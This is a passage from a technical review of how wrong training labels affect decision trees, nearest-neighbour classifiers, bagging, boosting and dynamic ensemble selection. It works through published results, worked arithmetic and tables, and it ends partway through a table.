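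The harm also depends on where the wrong labels are. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* describes small neural networks trained on artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. Wrong labels far from the true borders between classes did the most harm, clearly lowering accuracy at noise rates of only 10 and 20 per cent. Once most of the labels in a region far from these borders are wrong, the classifier draws a new border there and misclassifies inputs that would otherwise have been easy. Wrong labels close to a true border mostly affect inputs whose class was already uncertain.

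Boundary noise can still change the best rule, depending on how the experimenter creates it. If 40 per cent of the labels near the border are wrong in both classes, the best rule stays the same but becomes hard to learn. Ali and colleagues instead flip the label of every example below a confidence cut-off. Suppose their logistic regression gives class A a probability of 0.10 in a region where 80 per cent of the examples are really A. If the cut-off is above 0.10, every A label there becomes B and the B labels stay as they are. Then 80 per cent of the labels in that region are wrong, and a classifier could not learn the right answer from them, however much data it had.

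Where the logistic regression is right, the same procedure removes exceptions and makes the region easier to learn. Cannings and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. With five features and a 10 per cent flip rate at the border, k-NN's excess error fell by 8 per cent in theory when an example's chance of a wrong label rose steeply with its resemblance to the other class. It rose by 37 per cent when atypical examples were less likely to be mislabelled than typical ones. The average noise rate is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss.

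### Losses measured at 5 to 20 per cent

*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) covers logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree, k-NN and a small neural network on three datasets with between 1,000 and about 7,000 rows. The experimenters flipped training labels in steps of 10 per cent, kept the test labels clean and averaged five runs. They measured F1, which combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Flipping up to 20 per cent of the labels lowered F1 by no more than 10 per cent for most of the classifiers. The SVM and the neural network varied the most between runs on two of the datasets, so a single run could easily overstate or understate how well either tolerates wrong labels.

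*Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reports smaller losses for trees with a strict size limit. Its experiment used 50 artificial datasets and clean test labels.

| Tree | Test accuracy at 5% noise | At 15% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tree, at most two splits deep | 87.2% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Standard tree, four splits | 91.0% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Tree with slanted splits | 97.2% | 97.1% | 95.7% |

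Raising the noise rate from 5 to 15 per cent lowered the standard trees' scores by about one point, although results varied by several points between datasets. The first row also shows the effect of a tight depth limit, since the depth-two tree was already about 13 points short of a perfect score at the lowest noise rate. The trees with slanted splits did better because they could match the shape of the true borders between classes.

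Older results on real data show the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues tested a decision tree with at least 50 examples per leaf on six standard tabular datasets. On average, the tree lost 0.6 points at 10 per cent noise and 1.2 at 20 per cent, while an SVM with a curved boundary lost 1.9 and 3.4. The SVM was about one point ahead of the tree with no added noise and about one point behind it at 20 per cent.

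Newer pretrained models may do better still. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its model, also a network pretrained for tables, tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods on six two-class datasets when the experimenters replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones. If the random labels could include the true class, at most about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

### Recognising fitted noise and limiting it

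A classifier that has learned the true rule and none of the labelling mistakes agrees with only 1 − ρ of its training labels, where ρ is the share that are wrong. If a hand-checked sample shows that about 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a training accuracy of 100 per cent means that the classifier has reproduced all the wrong labels too. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) shows boosted trees fitting wrong labels as training proceeds. Early in training, accuracy on the noisy training labels was lower than accuracy on clean test labels by about the noise rate. With more training, accuracy rose on the noisy labels and fell on the clean ones.

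Training accuracy well above validation accuracy is a weaker sign, because overlapping classes and small datasets also produce a gap. Training accuracy moderately above 1 − ρ can also be harmless. In the 2025 tree experiment, the slanted trees fitted the noisy training labels better than the true rule did but still scored well on the clean test data.

Tree size is another useful sign of whether a decision tree is fitting wrong labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) describes pruning as a defence against fitting noise. A builder can flip another 5 per cent of the training labels and grow the tree again. If the number of leaves jumps, the settings allow the tree to fit individual labels.

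The remedies all make more labels share each decision:

- Pruning removes branches that do not improve accuracy on held-out data, or that improve it too little to justify their size. In the one-feature example at ρ = 0.10, cutting the tree back to its two original leaves lowers training accuracy from 100 to 90 per cent and raises true accuracy from 90 to 100.
- A depth limit or a minimum leaf size stops the splitting early. The minimum leaf size is the more direct control, since it sets how many labels vote in each leaf.
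- A larger k does the same for nearest neighbours. By the large-sample theory of Cannings and colleagues, the best k for five features is about 1.1 times its clean value at ρ = 0.05, 1.3 times at 0.10 and 1.8 times at 0.20. Much larger neighbourhoods reach across the class border and bring in examples of the other class.

The builder usually has to choose these settings with validation labels that are also noisy. This works under symmetric noise because the noise preserves the expected order of the candidates. In the one-feature example, the pruned tree scores 90 per cent on the noisy validation labels and the fully grown tree scores 82 per cent, so the builder would pick the right tree.

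*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only symmetric noise guarantees, whatever the data and the candidates, that the candidate with the highest noisy validation accuracy is also the most accurate on clean labels. In its example, 42 per cent of each class's labels were changed to one other class. The tree depth with the highest noisy validation accuracy was 18 per cent less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. The distortion should usually be smaller at noise rates of 5 to 20 per cent. Even so, if a check of the labels shows that the errors favour one class, correcting a few hundred validation labels by hand helps more than a finer search over tree depths.

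## Choosing how to build the ensemble: bagging, boosting or randomised trees

Pruning, larger leaves and larger neighbourhoods help protect a single classifier from wrong labels because each decision then depends on more labels. Voting across several classifiers can add similar protection, but it removes only errors on which the classifiers differ.

Suppose 21 classifiers each mislabel 20 per cent of inputs. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on only about 0.1 per cent of inputs. Suppose instead that all 21 are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs, and that each is also wrong, independently, on a ninth of the rest. Each classifier still has an error rate of 20 per cent. The vote removes almost all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so its error rate is 10 per cent, and adding more classifiers of the same kind would not lower it below that.

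Averaged scores behave the same way. If each of M members gives a score with variance σ², and any two scores have correlation r, the variance of the average is

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/M.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. Members trained on the same data usually have r above zero. The formula does not include any bias that all members share, and averaging does not change that bias.

Wrong labels cause both errors that only some members make and errors that members share. A single randomly flipped label may affect some members and not others. Class-dependent noise causes shared errors because it shifts every member's cut-off in the same direction. Members also fail together in regions where most labels are wrong, as can happen under the boundary noise of Ali and colleagues.

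### How bagging spreads the wrong labels

Each of bagging's random samples, called a bootstrap sample, usually consists of n draws from the n training examples. A particular example is missing from the sample with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368.

With bagging, about 37 members of a 100-member ensemble never train on a given wrong label. This changes which wrong labels each member trains on, but the share of wrong labels in each sample is still ρ on average.

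The other 63 members are trained on the wrong label, and they form a majority. Suppose a share s of them misclassify a nearby input because of it, while the members trained without it all classify that input correctly. A large ensemble then classifies the input correctly when 0.632s is below one half, which means s is below 0.79.

A single-nearest-neighbour classifier does not meet this condition. Every member trained on a mislabelled example assigns the wrong label to the inputs closest to that example, so s is 1 and bagging does not help. Decision trees with many features can do better, because the small leaf around a mislabelled example has a different shape in each tree and a nearby input often falls outside it.

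Smaller samples help when the members copy individual labels. With n/2 draws instead of n, each example is missing from about 61 per cent of the samples, so a single wrong label no longer decides the majority vote. For single-nearest-neighbour members in a region that truly belongs to one class, this lowers the error at ρ = 0.10 from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, assuming a large ensemble and independent labelling errors.

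Bagging offers little protection against a batch of similar mistakes. If an annotator mislabels five neighbouring examples, a full-size bootstrap sample omits all five with probability 0.368⁵, or 0.7 per cent, so nearly every member of the ensemble is trained on at least one of them.

### Bagging and AdaBoost at 5, 10 and 20 per cent noise

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared a single C4.5 tree with three ensembles of such trees:

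- Bagging trained 200 trees on bootstrap samples.
- Randomisation trained 200 trees on the full training set, and at each step picked one of the 20 best splits at random.
- AdaBoost trained up to 100 trees in sequence, reweighting the examples after each one.

On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost did best. It was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one. The gains could be large, as on a letter-recognition task where the error rate was 12.3 per cent for the single tree, 5.5 per cent for bagging and 2.7 per cent for AdaBoost.

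Dietterich then added symmetric noise to nine of the datasets, always replacing the true class with a different one. The table shows on how many datasets the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

| Comparison | No added noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging against AdaBoost | 0–5–4 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 6–0–3 |
| Randomisation against AdaBoost | 1–6–2 | 3–2–4 | 5–1–3 | 5–0–4 |
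| Bagging against randomisation | 3–3–3 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 2–0–7 |
| AdaBoost against a single tree | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–6–0 |
| Bagging against a single tree | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 7–0–2 |
| Randomisation against a single tree | 5–0–4 | 5–2–2 | 4–1–4 | 5–2–2 |

Most of AdaBoost's decline against bagging came with the first 5 per cent of wrong labels, when it went from five wins and no losses to one win and five losses. At 20 per cent, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets. Bagging never did significantly worse than a single tree at any noise rate.

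Dietterich corrupted the labels before splitting the data for cross-validation, so the test labels were noisy too. Random flips in the test labels shrink the gaps between methods without changing their expected order, so they are unlikely to have produced bagging's advantage and may have made it look smaller.

Other features of the design call for more caution. Dietterich chose the nine datasets because the methods had already differed on them, and used the test data to decide whether to prune each method's trees. The significance test also finds differences too often, as Dietterich acknowledged. A count of wins doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

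Dietterich also measured how far the trees in each ensemble agreed, with the statistic κ. If two trees agree on a share Θ₁ of the inputs and would agree on a share Θ₂ by chance, then

κ = (Θ₁ − Θ₂)/(1 − Θ₂).

An agreement score of 1 means the trees agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. On "sick", a two-class medical dataset, 20 per cent label noise made the bagged trees agree less, which means voting can correct more of their individual errors, but it hardly changed the agreement between randomised trees.

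The difference may arise because each bagged tree is trained without over a third of the wrong labels, while each randomised tree has to fit all of them. Dietterich thought this explanation plausible but difficult to verify. If it is right, a random forest, which normally draws bootstrap samples as well as randomising the splits, is a better choice than randomised trees that all learn from the full training set.

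### Where AdaBoost puts its weight

AdaBoost starts with equal weights that add up to 1. After each round it finds the weighted error ε, which is the total weight of the examples that the new classifier got wrong, and gives that classifier a vote of

α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

It then multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by e^α and the other weights by e^(−α), and rescales them all to add up to 1.

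Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples have flipped labels, and the first classifier predicts the true class every time. It disagrees only with the 50 flipped labels, so its error rate ε is 0.05 and e^α = √19 ≈ 4.36. Before rescaling, the flipped examples have a total weight of 0.05 × 4.36 = 0.218, and the other 950 have a total weight of 0.95/4.36 = 0.218. After rescaling, the flipped examples have half the total weight, and each counts 19 times as much as a correctly labelled example.

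| Share of labels flipped | Share of weight on flipped examples after one round | Weight of one flipped example relative to one correct example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 19 |
| 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 |

AdaBoost always reweights the data so that the latest classifier's mistakes hold half of the weight, whether or not any labels are wrong. In this example, all of those mistakes are on wrongly labelled points.

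In the next round, a classifier that also gives the true class every time would have a weighted error of exactly one half, so its α would be zero and it would get no vote. To get a vote, the second classifier has to fit some of the flipped labels, which harms the ensemble.

Suppose the second classifier fits ten of the mislabelled examples but misclassifies ten correctly labelled neighbours. Its weighted error is 0.405, which gives it a vote of 0.19, compared with 1.47 for the first classifier. Eight such classifiers would have to err on the same input to outvote the first. In this example, boosting therefore does little damage in a few rounds but can do a lot over many.

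Dietterich's measurements on "sick" with 20 per cent noise agree with this arithmetic. Of the 2,800 training examples, 560 were corrupted. Their share of the weight quickly settled at about one half, so the average corrupted example weighed four times as much as the average correct one. The first tree on real data is not perfect, so the exact match is partly luck. The share staying near one half is better evidence, because it means that later trees kept training on data weighted heavily towards mistakes.

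Those trees were poor classifiers. Many had a measured error of around 45 per cent, or a true error of roughly 42 per cent after correcting for noise in the test labels. Such a pool is also unpromising for dynamic selection, since most of its members do little better than guessing.

### Why a gentler penalty may not be enough

AdaBoost's reweighting comes from the penalty it minimises. Let F(x) be the weighted sum of the base classifiers' outputs for input x, and let y be the recorded label, +1 or −1. The margin is yF(x), which is positive when the ensemble agrees with the label and large when it does so confidently. AdaBoost chooses the base classifiers and their weights to reduce the sum of exp(−margin) over the training examples.

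LogitBoost, a related method, uses ln(1 + exp(−margin)) instead. If the ensemble confidently predicts the true class of a mislabelled example, with a margin of, say, −5, AdaBoost's penalty is 148 and LogitBoost's is 5. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, gives this difference as the reason LogitBoost should tolerate wrong labels much better than AdaBoost.

In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2009), Long and Servedio proved that a gentler penalty of this kind doesn't guarantee robustness. Their theorem covers every penalty that is convex (its graph never bends downwards) and smooth, never rises as the margin grows, is still falling at a margin of zero, and approaches zero for large margins. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the penalties behind AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost among those covered.

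For any such penalty and any symmetric noise rate between 0 and 0.5, Long and Servedio construct four training examples that a weighted vote of two base classifiers can label perfectly. When the labels are noisy, the booster chooses weights that misclassify two of the four examples. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes the booster has the exact proportions of right and wrong labels. Neither stopping after a fixed number of rounds nor setting a limit in advance on the total size of the weights prevents the failure.

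The construction is small enough to work through. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the two base classifiers simply output these features as scores. All four examples truly belong to the positive class:

- one example at (1, 0), which the first base classifier labels with great confidence;
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number;
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ).

The first base classifier alone labels all four examples correctly. If 10 per cent of the labels at each point are wrong, a large vote α₁ for this classifier incurs a large penalty on the wrong labels at (1, 0), so the booster keeps α₁ small. α₁ then contributes very little at the other three examples, and the booster can lower the penalty further by raising the second classifier's vote, α₂. Raising α₂ increases the puller's margin five times as much as it reduces each penalizer's margin.

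With AdaBoost's penalty and γ = 0.05, the total penalty is lowest at about α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 2.01. The scores are then 1.27 at (1, 0), 0.57 at the puller and −0.04 at the penalizers. The booster narrowly misclassifies the penalizers, which are half of the examples, because classifying them correctly would add a larger penalty on the other examples.

Long and Servedio also tested a similar design with base classifiers that output only yes or no. With 10 per cent noise and 100 rounds, the average training error over 100 datasets was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 for LogitBoost and 27 for MadaBoost. The correct rule would have had an error of at most about 10 per cent.

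This worst-case theorem proves that a bad dataset exists for each penalty and noise rate, but it doesn't show how often real data look like that. It also doesn't cover boosters that use branching programs, which route each input through a series of base classifiers instead of adding up their votes. Boosting of this kind can provably tolerate symmetric noise.

### Loss function or model?

Many later researchers blamed the convex penalty. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), for example, presents the theorem as a natural reason to use non-convex penalties, which can level off so that boosting stops putting more effort into examples it cannot fit.

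Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) disagree in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*. They argue that the failure comes from the model class used in the construction, linear separators, which must divide the data with one straight border. Their longer preprint of the same work, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), sets out a boosting algorithm that can build linear separators, decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same convex penalties.

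On Long and Servedio's four examples, the linear separators again fell to 50 per cent accuracy when γ was small enough. The trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers labelled every example correctly at every noise rate tested. The trees succeeded because symmetric noise does not change which class is in the majority within a leaf. Each leaf can also have its own score, so a wrong label that produces a large loss in one leaf does not affect the score in another. A tree with a single leaf is enough to classify the four examples correctly, because 90 per cent of the recorded labels are positive.

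The two results are compatible. Long and Servedio had pointed out that their proof relies on linear models, which force a choice between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones. They noted that a fully flexible model could avoid the failure by making every prediction with equally low confidence. Mansour and colleagues are right that convexity alone does not cause the failure. They also proved that linear models still fail under asymmetric penalties, which treat the two classes differently.

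Their positive result relies on the strong assumption that the booster learns from the whole domain, which makes the label shares in each leaf exact. AdaBoost still did badly when Dietterich used it to boost decision trees, most likely because real trees estimate these shares from a few examples and can give a single wrong label its own leaf. The compromise in the four-point example is a concern when boosting very simple base classifiers. With deep trees, fitted noise is the more likely problem, and larger leaves and fewer rounds are the first things to try. Gradient boosting programs such as XGBoost let users set both.

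### Whether an ensemble is more robust than its members

A method can have high accuracy after training labels are corrupted because it was already accurate with clean labels or because it lost little accuracy. Sáez, Galar and colleagues (2013), in *Tackling the problem of classification with noisy data using Multiple Classifier Systems*, separated these two effects on 40 datasets. They corrupted only the training labels and averaged 25 runs per dataset, so their figures measure the loss of accuracy more directly than Dietterich's do.

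They compared bagged C4.5 trees with a single C4.5 tree, and mixed ensembles with their individual classifiers. One mixed ensemble took a majority vote of an SVM, a C4.5 tree and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier. Another added one- and three-nearest-neighbour classifiers to these three.

In the table, "pairwise" noise changes the label of each member of the largest class to that of the second-largest class with probability 0.20. All other labels stay the same, so fewer than 20 per cent of all labels are wrong.

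| Method | Accuracy, no added noise | 5% symmetric | 10% symmetric | 20% symmetric | 20% pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 83.3 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| C4.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| One nearest neighbour | 81.4 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 82.3 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Vote of SVM, C4.5 and five neighbours | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
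| Vote of all five classifiers | 83.7 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Bagged C4.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.0 |

Bagging was significantly more robust than the single tree at every symmetric noise rate. At 10 per cent noise, bagged C4.5 lost 0.3 points and the single tree lost 0.9. At 20 per cent, bagged C4.5 lost 1.6 points and the single tree lost 3.0.

The mixed votes were usually more accurate than their members, but under symmetric noise at least one member was always at least as robust as the vote. With 20 per cent symmetric noise, the three-way vote lost 2.8 points of accuracy, compared with 6.7 for the SVM and 2.2 for the five-nearest-neighbour classifier. The vote was still 2.6 points more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifier at that noise level, which makes it the better choice.

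Expanding the mixed ensemble from three members to five lowered its accuracy by nearly two points, even without added noise. This is probably because three of the five were nearest-neighbour classifiers, which tend to make errors together and can outvote the other two.

Pairwise noise removed bagging's advantage in robustness. At 20 per cent, bagged C4.5 lost 2.2 points and the single tree lost 2.1, although bagging stayed about two points ahead in accuracy. Bagging also lost more than under 20 per cent symmetric noise, even though fewer labels were wrong. Sáez and colleagues attribute this to diversity, because errors spread over all the classes make the bagged trees differ more. When all the errors change one class to another, the trees tend to learn the same mistake, so voting can't correct it.

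These results support bagging as a default when errors are scattered. If a hand-checked sample shows that most errors are in one direction, correcting labels in the affected class is likely to help more than adding trees. A mixed vote is also worth trying then, since the three-way vote did slightly better than bagging at 5, 10 and 20 per cent pairwise noise.

### Boosters designed for wrong labels

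Newer methods try to keep boosting's accuracy on clean data without its attachment to wrong labels. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, do this with a method called RMBoost, which limits how much any example can count. It chooses votes μ for the base classifiers to maximise

(average margin) − λ‖μ‖₁, with every score F(x) between −½ and ½,

where ‖μ‖₁ is the total size of the votes and λ is a small constant, by default 1/√n. Because of the limit on F(x), one wrong label can change the average margin by at most 1/n. Under AdaBoost's penalty, there is no such ceiling.

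RMBoost takes its name from an equivalent description of the method, in which it minimises the worst-case error over all distributions of inputs and labels that roughly match the training data. The match is judged by the average performance of each base classifier.

Mazuelas and Álvarez prove a guarantee for any kind of label noise, including labels that an attacker has chosen. The error exceeds that of an ideal version, trained on unlimited clean data, by at most

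ε_opt + (ε_est + 2ρ + λ)‖μ − μ₀‖₁.

Here ε_opt allows for imperfect optimisation, ε_est allows for limited data, and μ₀ holds the ideal version's votes. The bound is loose, since a corruption rate of 10 per cent adds 20 percentage points to the permitted error if the votes differ by a total of 1. The bound also applies to a version of the classifier that picks labels partly at random, while the experiments used the ordinary version, whose error can in theory be twice as high. A stronger result holds for symmetric noise, where the effect of the noise disappears as the training set grows.

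The main experiment used default settings, 100 random splits and eight two-class datasets with 540 to 1,055 examples each. The averages below are calculated from each dataset's rounded results.

| Method | Average error, no added noise | Average error, 10% symmetric noise | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 3.9 |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 3.2 |
| BrownBoost (non-convex) | 19.9% | 22.4% | 2.5 |
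| XGBoost with a squared penalty | 21.4% | 23.3% | 1.8 |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 |

RMBoost had the lowest average error both with and without added noise. XGBoost with a squared penalty lost as little accuracy to the noise as RMBoost, but was already 3.5 points less accurate without it. LogitBoost lost only slightly less accuracy than AdaBoost, a much smaller difference than one would expect from their penalties of 5 and 148.

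The figures at 20 per cent are less certain. The paper's summary gives a 4.1-point increase in RMBoost's error, but the results for the separate datasets average about 5.4. Both are well below AdaBoost's increase of almost 9. Mazuelas and Álvarez also flipped the labels of the 10 per cent of training examples that a LogitBoost model had classified most confidently. This raised AdaBoost's error by 8.1 points and RMBoost's by less than half as much.

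RMBoost's advantage was smaller in a second experiment with more data, which used 5,000 training examples from each of three much larger datasets. At 10 per cent symmetric noise, AdaBoost's error rose by between 0 and 2 points and RMBoost's by at most 1. On the forest cover dataset, AdaBoost still had the lower error, 22 per cent against 23. RMBoost therefore looks most useful for small datasets, which also suit it because its running time grows faster with the number of examples than AdaBoost's does.

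Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, start from a different problem. A large error can come from a wrong label or from a difficult example near the class border, and a booster that ignores all large errors loses useful examples. Their method, a form of gradient boosting, looks at how each example's error changes over the rounds. In every round it

1. calculates each example's residual, roughly the recorded label minus the current prediction;
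2. adds the residual's sign, as a 1 or a 0, to that example's history;
3. measures how irregular the history is with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that a computer can compress well;
4. rescales these complexities to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the example's weight by exp(−complexity).

The most irregular example therefore keeps at least 37 per cent of the weight it would otherwise have had.

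ITBoost assumes that errors are random and that mislabelled examples have more irregular histories than correctly labelled ones. Su and colleagues exclude systematic and adversarial errors, because these can produce steady histories like those of difficult but correctly labelled examples. The excluded errors include much of the noise found in real audits, such as the memos labelled as letters in RVL-CDIP.

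The assumption also fails under the logistic loss, which Su and colleagues use in their theory. The residual is then the recorded label minus a predicted probability, so it is always positive for examples labelled 1 and always negative for examples labelled 0. Every history is therefore constant, and its complexity can't separate right labels from wrong ones. The method needs a different loss, such as squared error, under which a prediction can overshoot the label and change the residual's sign.

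ITBoost's reported results are very strong, even without added noise. It reached 91.7 per cent accuracy on the Bioresponse dataset, where the best of seven rivals reached 80.6, and 91.8 per cent on Jasmine, where the best rival reached 83.2. Gains this large on clean data are hard to attribute to protection against wrong labels, and they need independent replication before a builder relies on them.

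There is less evidence on added noise. It comes only from plots for the Jasmine dataset, in which ITBoost stayed ahead as the noise increased. The comparison left out other noise-robust boosters, including RobustBoost. ITBoost was also slow, taking 14 seconds on Jasmine, while LightGBM, a standard gradient boosting program, took 0.2 seconds.

Neither study included bagged trees or a random forest, so it is still unclear whether a repaired booster beats plain bagging when 5 to 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. A builder can find out for a particular dataset by training both on the same noisy labels and scoring them on a few hundred test examples with hand-checked labels.

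## How dynamic selection picks classifiers, and how a wrong label misleads it

Bagging and boosting combine their pools in a fixed way. For each new input, a neighbour-based method of dynamic selection instead

1. finds the region of competence, the k nearest examples in the selection set;
2. scores each base classifier by comparing its answers for those neighbours with their recorded labels;
3. uses the scores to select one or more base classifiers, or to give them different numbers of votes;
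4. combines the selected classifiers' answers for the input, usually by majority vote.

Step 1 depends only on the features, so wrong labels can't affect it. In step 2, agreeing with the recorded label raises a base classifier's score, even if that label is wrong.

### Six selection rules

The rules differ mainly in steps 2 and 3. In the example below, the input's true class is A, and the pool has three base classifiers, P, Q and R. The seven neighbours are numbered from closest to farthest from the input, and all their recorded labels are correct.

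| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | The input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | |
| P's answer | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Q's answer | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| R's answer | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |

Woods and colleagues proposed overall local accuracy (OLA) and local class accuracy (LCA). OLA calculates the share of the k neighbours that each base classifier labels correctly, then uses the classifier with the highest share. P scores 7/7, Q 5/7 and R 4/7, so OLA uses P and predicts A. If two classifiers tie for the highest share, the default in DESlib's *Overall Local Accuracy (OLA)* is to use the one that comes first in the pool.

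Local class accuracy (LCA) considers only the neighbours to which a base classifier gives the same class as it gives the input, and calculates the share whose recorded label agrees. Q gives class B to the input and to three neighbours, two of which really are B, so it scores 2/3. P scores 4/4 and R scores 4/7, so LCA also uses P.

Descriptions of LCA differ in what they divide by. The formula in DESlib's *Local Class Accuracy (LCA)* works as described above, but a sentence on the same page describes counting only neighbours recorded as belonging to the class. Walmsley's pseudocode divides by k, which favours classifiers that predict the class often. A builder should check the code before comparing published LCA results.

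Multiple classifier behaviour (MCB) first calculates, for each neighbour, the share of classifiers in the pool that predict the same class for it as for the input. It drops the neighbour if this share is below a threshold, 0.7 by default in DESlib's *Multiple Classifier Behaviour (MCB)*. It then measures each classifier's accuracy on the remaining neighbours. If one classifier is ahead by a set margin, MCB uses it, and otherwise the whole pool votes. In the example, the pool has three classifiers, so the share reaches 0.7 only when all three match, and only neighbour 2 remains. P and R both label it correctly, so neither is ahead and the pool votes for A by two to one.

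Ko, Sabourin and Britto introduced the two KNORA rules (short for "k-nearest oracles") in 2008. KNORA-E, where E stands for "eliminate", keeps only the base classifiers that label every neighbour correctly and lets them vote. If no classifier qualifies, the rule drops the farthest neighbour and checks again. Only P qualifies in the example.

KNORA-U gives each base classifier one vote for every neighbour it labels correctly (DESlib, *k-Nearest Oracle Union (KNORA-U)*). P casts seven votes for A, R casts four for A, and Q casts five for B, so KNORA-U predicts A by 11 votes to 5.

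META-DES replaces the fixed formula with a learned judge, a second classifier that predicts whether a given base classifier will label a given input correctly. Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues (2015), in *META-DES*, describe each pairing of a base classifier and an input by 21 numbers:

- seven that record whether the base classifier labels each of the seven neighbours correctly;
- seven with the probability it gives to each neighbour's class;
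- its overall local accuracy;
- five that record whether it labels correctly the five examples on which the pool's answers most resemble its answers for the input;
- its confidence about the input, measured by the distance from its own border.

A small neural network marks each base classifier as competent or incompetent for a new input, and the competent ones vote. The network is trained on a separate set of labelled examples, where the labels show which base classifiers were right.

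### What one changed label does

Suppose the recorded label of neighbour 2 changes from A to B. The base classifiers stay the same, and so do their answers.

| Rule | Answer with correct labels | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| OLA | A (P scores 7/7) | P and Q tie at 6/7, so their order in the pool decides |
| LCA | A (P scores 4/4) | B (Q scores 3/3, P 3/4) |
| MCB | A (the whole pool votes) | B (only Q matches the one remaining neighbour) |
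| KNORA-E | A (P qualifies) | B (Q matches the nearest six) |
| KNORA-U | A, 11 votes to 5 | A, 9 votes to 6 |
| Static vote | A, 2 votes to 1 | A, 2 votes to 1 |

Walmsley gives the same illustration for OLA, in which scores of seven and five both become six. LCA is more sensitive to wrong labels because it divides by a smaller number. Q's score is based on three neighbours, so one changed label moves it by a third.

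The example required bad luck, because Q had to be wrong about the same neighbour whose label changed. If the label of neighbour 1 had changed instead, every rule would still have answered A, because all three base classifiers agree on neighbour 1. A wrong label misdirects the choice only if the classifiers disagree about that neighbour, and the wrong choice reduces accuracy only if they also disagree about the input. However, a pool of 100 classifiers often contains one that misclassifies the mislabelled neighbour.

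### Two routes of harm

Wrong labels in the training data degrade the base classifiers. Unlike a static vote, dynamic selection can also suffer from wrong labels in the selection data, which distort the scores it uses to choose classifiers.

The two kinds of harm reinforce each other when the training data are also used as the selection set. In the earlier one-feature example at ρ = 0.10, the fully grown decision tree matched every training label, while the more accurate pruned tree matched only 90 per cent of them.

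If the training data also serve as the selection set, the fully grown tree gets a perfect score on the neighbours of every input. The pruned tree loses a point for each neighbour with a wrong label. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the probability that at least one of seven neighbours has a wrong label is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. OLA and KNORA-E therefore pick the fully grown tree, which is the worse one, for about half of all inputs and rate the two equally for the rest.

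With fresh selection examples at the same noise rate, the pruned tree scores higher on average, as it did on the noisy validation labels, because memorisation no longer raises a tree's score.

Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2011), in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*, attribute a similar failure of KNORA-E to overfitting. They argue that when an odd example lies among the neighbours, the classifier that gets it right has probably overfitted. But their neighbours came from a separate validation set, so no base classifier had trained on those labels. A classifier can match an odd label simply because its border is in the wrong place, as Q's is at neighbour 2. A separate selection set therefore prevents a classifier from being selected for memorising a label, but it can still be selected because its error happens to match a wrong one.

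### How the gap between classifiers shrinks

Let a be a base classifier's true local accuracy, the chance that it labels a neighbour correctly. Wrong selection labels change a local score just as wrong test labels change a measured accuracy, so with two classes and symmetric noise the expected score is

a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

If two classifiers have true local accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected gap between their scores is (1 − 2ρ)(a₁ − a₂). The better classifier still scores higher on average, but the gap is smaller, and with only seven neighbours chance can easily erase or reverse it.

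Take two classifiers with local accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 that err independently. They disagree on a share 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 of the neighbours, and only those neighbours can separate their scores. A wrong label doesn't change how often they disagree. It gives the credit to the wrong one. Over seven neighbours, the expected gap divided by its standard deviation is

√7 × 0.2(1 − 2ρ) / √(0.34 − 0.04(1 − 2ρ)²).

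The table gives this ratio and the exact chances of each outcome.

| ρ | Expected scores | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Better classifier ahead | Tie | Worse classifier ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.97 | 74% | 18% | 9% |
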